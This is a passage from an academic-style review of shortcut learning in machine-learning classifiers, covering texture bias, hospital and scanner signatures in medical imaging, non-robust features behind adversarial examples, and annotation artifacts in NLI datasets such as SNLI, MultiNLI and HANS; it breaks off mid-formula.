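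Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question the original cue-conflict images. When they asked people to name the textures in them, agreement was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new test from clearer images that each show either a shape or a texture on its own. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. Since the new images contain no conflict, this result is better evidence of which cues the network can recognise than of which one it follows when they disagree.

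The evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2018 paper's title makes. When texture and shape conflicted in repainted images, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in the 2010s classified by texture rather than shape far more often than people did. It is unsettled whether those networks depend more on texture or on shape in ordinary photographs, because the answer changes with how researchers remove each cue. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

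### Which hospital took the X-ray

In medicine, the cue is often a trace of where or how the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted cases where a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The hospital was therefore a strong predictor of the label.

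A separate network, trained only to identify which hospital an image came from, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image.

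To test whether a pneumonia model relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, Zech and colleagues compared its AUC on combined and separate hospital data. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by hospital reached 0.861 on the combined set, so much of the model's 0.931 came from distinguishing the hospitals.

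In Indiana, the same model's AUC was 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for models each trained on data from a single hospital. These differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The test on the combined set greatly overstated how well the model would work elsewhere, but these results don't show that combining the data made the model worse.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues controlled how well the hospital predicted the disease. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. Only the way the cases were split between the hospitals changed:

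| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict the disease, the model performed about equally well on data like its training data and on data from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the model scored better on data like its training data and tended to score worse on the Indiana data. This is structural conflict in a medical task, since using the hospital improved accuracy on data like the training data.

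Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

Testing a model at other hospitals would not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs might learn to detect the tube instead. It could score well at any hospital that treats the condition the same way, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

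Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, cite two other cases in which by-products of clinical work can correlate with the diagnosis. Winkler and colleagues (2019) compared a classifier's answers for the same moles with and without the ink that doctors draw around suspicious ones. The ink made the classifier more likely to call a harmless mole a melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came largely from different sources. Differences between the sources affected the models' predictions, and the models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. These models, like the pneumonia networks, are from an earlier generation.

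### Medical foundation models

Newer medical classifiers often build on a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a smaller classifier predicts the diagnosis from them. This approach is common in pathology, where laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them. Stains and scanners differ between medical centres, so the images can contain signs of which centre produced them.

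De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models and found that the features of all of them strongly reflected the medical centre an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, the features of nine of the ten were enough to identify the centre with 93 to 99% accuracy. De Jong and colleagues also compared how often images with similar features shared a biological class with how often they shared a centre. Only Virchow2's features matched images by class more often than by centre, with a ratio slightly above 1.

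The strength of the signature varies between models. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), features from the model PLIP clustered strongly by centre, while those from KEEP did so much less. The signature persists in newer models, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) treats robustness to it as a core requirement for clinical use.

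Identifying the centre from a model's features shows only that the information is present, not that the model learned it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) finds that the site where a brain scan was taken can be identified from the features of a foundation model that has not yet been trained. Differences between scanners are already in the images, and an untrained network can preserve them.

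There is better evidence that the signature affects diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues found that errors in classifying cancer types were not random, and traced them to slides that resembled those of other cancers from the same centre. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) likewise attributes the failures of brain-scan models on new datasets to the way the models encode images from each dataset.

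Kömen and colleagues tested 20 pathology models on a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that none of the models was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the drops in performance from one centre to another. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692.

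The clearest way to isolate the scanner's effect is to scan the same slides on different machines, which keeps the tissue constant. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study that did this. AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, shifted with the scanner. Neither model size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted robustness in that study.

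A shift in calibration can matter even when AUC does not change. Suppose a clinic orders further tests whenever a model puts the chance of cancer above 20%. If the model estimates 25% for a slide imaged on one scanner and 15% for the same slide imaged on another, the patient's follow-up depends on the scanner. AUC measures only how the model ranks patients, so it would not reveal this if the ranking were the same on both scanners.

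## Image patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Image classifiers can rely on cues that people can see once somebody points them out, such as the grass behind a cow or the ink around a mole. They can also rely on patterns that people can't make sense of even when they know where to look. Like any other useful cue, these patterns raise the score on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Builders usually don't know the patterns exist, so they can hardly have intended the model to use them.

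### Patterns that a tiny change can reverse

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the alteration is usually too small for people to notice, but it can change a network's label for a picture of a panda from "panda" to "gibbon".

Many early explanations treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by overfitting or the geometry of high-dimensional data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that many of them arise from patterns that do predict the label. They call these patterns non-robust features because they help classify new images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

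Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some ρ above 0:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if some correlation γ above 0 survives even the most damaging alteration δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes below a certain size:

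E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel is on average 0.02 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, but it also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is a poor guide to the class, but the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 within each class, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. If someone shifts every pixel by 0.04 towards the other class, which is one twenty-fifth of a pixel's standard deviation, the average changes sign and the same rule is wrong about 98% of the time. In the notation above, the correlation goes from 0.89 to −0.89.

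### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could predict the label. They used CIFAR-10 (a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog and ship) and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

The researchers first trained a network on the ordinary images. For each training image, they then chose a target class and altered the image very slightly so that the network would classify it as the target. They relabelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

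In one version they picked the target at random for each image. In another they fixed it by class, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". The new networks' accuracy on ordinary images was:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |
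| Guessing | 10% | about 11% |

The fixed-target scores are lower but provide stronger evidence. With random targets, the alteration might add a faint trace of visible features to the image, such as a little more blue in a dog relabelled as a plane, and the new network could learn from that trace. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that fixed targets control for this. Every "cat" in that training set looks like a dog, so a network that learned from visible features would label ordinary dogs as cats and get almost every test image wrong. The network that scored 43.7% must have learned something about real cats from alterations that people can't see.

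The fixed targets also close a gap in the definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that adding a visible, predictive feature to a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though all of its predictive power comes from the visible part. A network trained on such features would have learned to associate the visible part with the wrong label and failed the test.

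Another commentator, Eric Wallace, objected that the new network might only be copying the first one, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this description. But the new network could copy only what the alterations contained. If the first network's response to them had depended on patterns that don't predict real labels, the new network would have failed on ordinary images.

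In this experiment, the rule the network learns is completely different from the one its builders intended. A person who studied the fixed-target images would learn to call dogs cats, but a network can learn from them to recognise cats. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that someone could alter every CIFAR-10 training image imperceptibly and leave all the labels correct, so that anyone who inspected the training set would find nothing wrong with it. A network trained on those images would still give systematically shifted answers 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

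### Faults of a single network

Nakkiran mainly argues that other adversarial examples involve no real feature of the data. He altered images to fool one network while ten similar networks, trained from different random starting values, still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Standard alterations, made without the ten extra networks, fooled a new network 52.1% of the time.

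When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and gave 75.9% of them the label a person would have learned from the relabelled set. The alterations exploited a fault in one network's weights and contained nothing another network could learn from.

Nakkiran's replication with standard alterations also shows how much the original result depends on its settings. The new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of images and the label suggested by visible features for 40.4%. Under a different limit on the size of the alterations, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Non-robust features were learnable in both cases, but they outweighed the visible ones only in the second.

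A model can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule can separate the two classes even if every pixel shifts by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all of them, including those with wrong labels. A shift of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

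Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. If some do, fixing the network's faults will not remove those. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting values, recorded how far an alteration moved the copies' average output, and divided this by the usual distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had changed class, while a score near 0 means only the attacked network was fooled.

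On CIFAR-10, the result depended on how much the attacker could change each image. When each colour value could move by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, which suggests faults. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Both kinds of alteration are hard to see, so neither explanation covers the whole phenomenon. The measure assumes that copies of a network learn the same real features. If only one copy learned a feature, the measure would count an attack on that feature as a fault.

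Crawford and colleagues also reproduced both earlier retraining results. Networks trained on standard alterations scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, while networks trained on examples built with Nakkiran's method scored 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

The two weaknesses respond to different remedies, which is further evidence that they are distinct. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method designed to find parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to alter features that the copies shared was 0.38 with or without it. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images with their correct labels, raised that average to 1.61.

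### Parts of visible things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than statistical oddities of a particular image collection that are unrelated to anything people see. Such a fragment would predict "dog" well and be easy to alter, but would look like noise on its own.

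They tested this by combining two of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions. They trained a network on relabelled images with fixed targets, so that only non-robust features could help it, then tested it on images rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have scored below chance, because it had learned to attach visible features to the wrong classes. On nine-class ImageNet it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is much weaker, because the network scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, only slightly above chance at 10%.

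This overlap would explain why researchers have had trouble removing non-robust features from a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attacks of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. Under attacks of 8/255, it classified 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The successful attacks mostly used features that the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features contain non-robust ones, which the new network learned.

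Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation of why the alterations look like noise. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Each feature then slightly activates other, unrelated features. These side effects are small on ordinary images, but an attacker can slightly change many features at once so that the effects add up. The alteration looks meaningless because it mixes many unrelated features, although each may be meaningful.

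Gorton and Lewis studied small artificial networks that represented 100 features with only 20 units. They found that more superposition made these networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They suggest that superposition also explains the relabelling result, because the altered images would carry combinations of useful features. But the result holds even when the new network has a different architecture, so this explanation seems to require different networks to mix features in similar ways.

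### Five per cent of the pixels

Adversarial examples are artificial, so they don't show what networks do with unaltered pixels. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* by deleting most of each image. They say a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant.

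Their method looks for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels S that keeps the network confident when everything else is masked. If f_c(x_S) is the probability that the network gives to class c when it receives only those pixels, the condition is:

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen threshold, such as 99%. To find the subset, the program repeatedly masks whichever remaining pixel reduces the network's confidence least. The pixels that survive longest are the ones that the network needs most.

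For CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, less than 5% of the pixels was enough on average to keep that confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so 5% is about 50 scattered pixels. One network scored 95.2% on full test images and 94.8% on only the most important 5% of each image's pixels. Four people classifying 100 of these reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see the full images. Their score was above the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps because a few blue pixels suggest a plane or a ship.

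A network trained on ImageNet needed about 9% of the pixels, on average, to stay at least 90% confident. These pixels were concentrated along the borders of the images and often lay outside the object. For a traffic light, the network needed only pixels from the sky. But the search method may partly explain the border result, and other sets of pixels would also be enough for the network. ImageNet images are too large to test one pixel at a time, so Carter and colleagues used a faster procedure that masks pixels in batches. On CIFAR-10, this procedure also tended to select pixels near the edges, while the slower method generally found different subsets that were equally sufficient.

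A subset of pixels that is enough for the network to classify an image does not show what the network relies on when it is given the whole image. The network might recognise a dog from its head, from its legs or from 50 scattered dots, and the search would return whichever set was smallest. A masked image is also very different from anything in the training data.

To check that the dots carry real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the dots alone. These networks scored up to 95.0% on test images reduced in the same way. That score may overstate how much information the pixels themselves carry. The researchers had used the original network to select the pixels, and the selection depended on the class it had predicted, so the positions of the dots could reveal that prediction. The control experiment, which kept a random 5% of each image, is a fairer guide. Networks trained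 on those images scored between 50% and 54%, so scattered pixels carry a surprising amount of information about the class, but not enough to explain the 95% score.

The pixels that are enough for one network to classify an image are often not enough for another. A second network with the same architecture, trained on full images from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first network's reduced images correctly. Adversarial training, which can make a classifier resistant to tiny alterations, did not solve the problem. A network trained that way was still confident on pixel subsets that looked like nonsense to people.

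### Error or discovery

A pattern in an image can be real even if people can't see it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, a task radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. The networks could still predict race after a filter had removed so much of the image that no anatomy was recognisable.

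The pattern is therefore a discovery about X-rays, though nobody has fully explained it. Using it could still be an error in a tool meant to detect disease, because the model might rely on race instead of signs of illness, and a doctor who checked the image would have no way to notice. Testing can settle whether a pattern holds in new places, but not whether a model should use it.

There is poor evidence that the non-robust features isolated by the relabelling experiment still predict the label elsewhere. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, with random targets. On tissue images with nine classes, a network trained only on relabelled images scored 59.2%, against 11% for guessing. They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on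 robust features. On the tissue images, the ordinary network scored 88.6% and the adversarially trained one 76.1%. When the test images were degraded by blur, noise and similar damage, the ordinary network scored 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%.

This is another example of structural conflict, because avoiding non-robust features lowers a model's score on the same-distribution test by 12 points. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on where the model will be used. If a hospital's images will always resemble the training data, the ordinary network is the better classifier. Their tests used artificial damage and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. On one of the five datasets, chest X-rays for pneumonia, adversarial training did not help with damaged images.

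Researchers can also judge a feature by whether it helps with tasks other than the one that produced it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks without labels, for instance by having them match differently edited versions of the same picture, and then checked how well the resulting features supported classification. On a reduced version of ImageNet, images rebuilt to contain only robust features gave 78% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave under this method. Images rebuilt to contain only non-robust features gave 7%, compared with 65% when the network trained on labels. Both sets of images came from networks trained on labels, so their origin alone does not explain the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one way of learning than to real properties of objects.

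These features can also mislead a network when nobody has tampered with the image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true for 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 4.3% to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of those pictures right. Part of that improvement would have happened anyway, because the network had started with all of those pictures wrong and could not do worse. Still, the 10.0% and 4.3% figures suggest that non-robust features help on ordinary photographs more often than they hurt.

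The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), connects the dispute to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds examined after that date to be green. The observations fit both descriptions, just as the training images in the stars-and-moons problem fitted both shape and location. W. V. Quine's answer was that evolution shaped people to notice the properties worth tracking. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the features they notice but does not justify dismissing the ones they miss as worthless.

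Buckner adds a third possibility, that some of these patterns are artefacts, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as it passes because of the Doppler effect. Someone who doesn't know about the effect might conclude that the horn itself had changed, while weather forecasters use the effect to measure speed. On this view, people can use a non-robust feature safely only once they know where it comes from. The feature might be a property of the dog in the image, such as the texture of its nose, as Springer and colleagues' account would allow. It might instead be a side effect of superposition, in which case it comes at least partly from the network and may disappear when someone trains a different one.

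## Text classifiers that use word choice and word overlap

Text classifiers also rely on unintended cues, which are often ordinary words that anyone can read. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or might or might not be true (neutral). The builders intend the model to compare the two sentences, but because of how people wrote the standard datasets, it can score well without doing so.

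### Sentences written to fit a label

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) takes its premises from photo captions. Its builders showed each caption to paid online crowd workers and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset, used the same method on several genres of text. Workers therefore knew the label before they wrote the sentence, and many found quick ways to produce each kind.

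Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that these habits left traces, which they call annotation artifacts. One SNLI premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The three hypotheses written for it each contain a typical clue:

| Label | Hypothesis | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | "at least" and "people" make the details vaguer |
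| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | an added purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | "not" |

The dataset contains many similar clues. "Nobody" and "no" suggest contradiction, and so does "sleeping", because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" also suggests contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Length is another clue, since neutral hypotheses have a median of nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

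SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They included an example about two dogs running through a field, with an entailed sentence about animals outdoors and a neutral sentence about puppies running to catch a stick. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset, and purpose clauses such as "to catch a stick" became a sign of neutral sentences.

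### Guessing the label without the premise

To measure how well these clues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. This makes it a partial-input baseline, a model that receives too little of the input to do the intended task. The classifier uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI examples and 53.9% of MultiNLI examples correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%.

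To test whether models given both sentences use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. They tested three of the best NLI models of the time on each group. The most accurate, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones.

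The gap suggests that the headline score overstated DIIN's ability to do the intended task, but it doesn't show by how much. A model that followed fastText's rule exactly would have scored 0% on the hard examples, so DIIN was also using other information, presumably including the premise. Some easy examples are also easy for a legitimate reason. A sentence about a dog does entail one about an animal, even if "animal" is also a statistical clue.

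Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, made a harsher test by choosing examples in which every telltale phrase pointed to the wrong label. They found such phrases by counting. For example, 99.7% of the SNLI hypotheses containing the capitalised word "Nobody" were contradictions. The table gives accuracy on SNLI examples where the phrases pointed to the right label and where they pointed to the wrong one:

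| Model | Phrases point to right label | Phrases point to wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| BERT | 98.2% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | 98.9% | 75.8% |

The pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, did better than InferSent but still lost more than 20 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from bad labels. In one of the hard examples, the premise mentions a bare-chested man and the hypothesis mentions a gentleman with "no chest hair". The dataset labels this pair as entailment, but a bare-chested man may well have a hairy chest, so a model that gave a different answer was not necessarily misled by the word "no".

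### Word overlap and the HANS test

Other shortcuts do use both sentences, but only superficially. A hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed in these datasets, perhaps because workers often wrote entailed sentences by deleting words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed that NLI models learn three rules of this kind:

| Rule | What the model accepts as entailed | Premise | Wrongly accepted hypothesis |
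|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. In MultiNLI's training set of 392,702 examples, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. For the subsequence rule the counts are 1,274 and 72, and for the constituent rule they are 1,004 and 58. The exceptions may not prevent a model from learning the rules. Of the 261 examples that contradict the lexical overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis,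 as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models had learned these rules. They wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence like "the book read the student" as absurd without using grammar. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions.

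Of four models trained on MultiNLI, BERT scored highest on the ordinary test, at 84%. On HANS, it was right 95 to 99% of the time when the answer was entailment. When the answer was non-entailment, it scored 16% on lexical overlap, 4% on subsequences and 16% on constituents, where chance is 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". That figure comes from a single trained model, and *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports scores from 0% to 66% on these swaps across repeated training runs.

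HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people as well as for models. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple checks, and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%). The models' errors were almost all in one direction, so difficulty alone can't explain them.

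The scores are consistent with a model that follows the overlap rules, but they don't quite prove that it does. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so the test has no low-overlap examples for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, simple sentence about doctors and lawyers would get the same scores. The training counts make overlap the more likely explanation.

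### Is the data or the architecture to blame?

A model might fail HANS because its architecture can't represent the grammar involved, or because its training data didn't require it to use that grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested this by retraining the models with 30,000 added examples built from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. None of the added examples appeared in the test.

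BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore represent a rule that handled both tests without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. This is underspecification rather than structural conflict. The original training data did not favour the better rule strongly enough for BERT to learn it.

The Decomposable Attention model's architecture gives it no information about word order, so it can't distinguish "the doctor saw the lawyer" from "the lawyer saw the doctor", and no amount of data could have taught it the intended rule. After the extra training, it still scored 26% on the lexical overlap examples where the correct answer was non-entailment, and its MultiNLI accuracy dropped from 72.4% to 66.0%.

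The perfect scores may overstate what BERT learned, because it could have memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training data and tested BERT on those. When they left out the subject-object swaps, BERT still got 100% of them right. But when the only passives in the extra data were ones whose hypothesis was entailed, BERT got 0% of the non-entailed passives right, and it also got 0% in the reverse case. The extra data was meant to remove a shortcut, but it had apparently taught BERT a new one, which was to give every passive premise the same label.

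Some of the improvement carried over to a new kind of sentence. On comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with the two animals swapped in the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Researchers have since developed debiasing methods meant to weaken such shortcuts without requiring a template for each.

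### An argument test that BERT seemed to pass

A task that appears to require more reasoning can contain the same kind of cue. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model is given a claim and a reason for it, and must choose which of two warrants, or assumptions, links the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, in which case the reason would support the opposite claim.

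In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained the larger version of BERT on this task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average for people without training in the task. This was surprising because the task seems to need knowledge about the world, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples.

They then gave BERT only the two warrants, which makes the intended task impossible. Its best run still scored 71%. One cue was the word "not". In about 64% of all examples, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. In the test set, this cue was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must also have used others.

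Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to cues in the reasons and claims, because BERT's best run improved by four points when it received the reason as well as the warrants, and by two when it received the claim as well as the warrants. This evidence is weak because it compares the best of 20 runs whose scores varied widely. The median score fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added.

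Niven and Kao's balanced test is much more convincing. For each example, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For the negated claim "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every pair of warrants therefore appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, scored 53% in its best run and 50% on average. They conclude that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The result supports this for BERT trained on this small dataset, but it does not show what a model could learn from more or better data.

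### Is every single-word cue spurious?

It seems obvious that "cat" should not indicate a contradiction. It is less obvious whether a classifier of film reviews should treat "amazing" as a sign of praise. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task with two labels a competency problem if, for every single feature xᵢ,

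P(y | xᵢ) = 1/2

They argue that no word on its own is evidence for any answer, because context can reverse any word's contribution. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone.

Gardner and colleagues model how real datasets depart from this ideal. Suppose a person collecting examples rejects a share r of those in which a certain word appears with the negative label. The probability that an example containing the word is positive then becomes

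1 / (2 − r)

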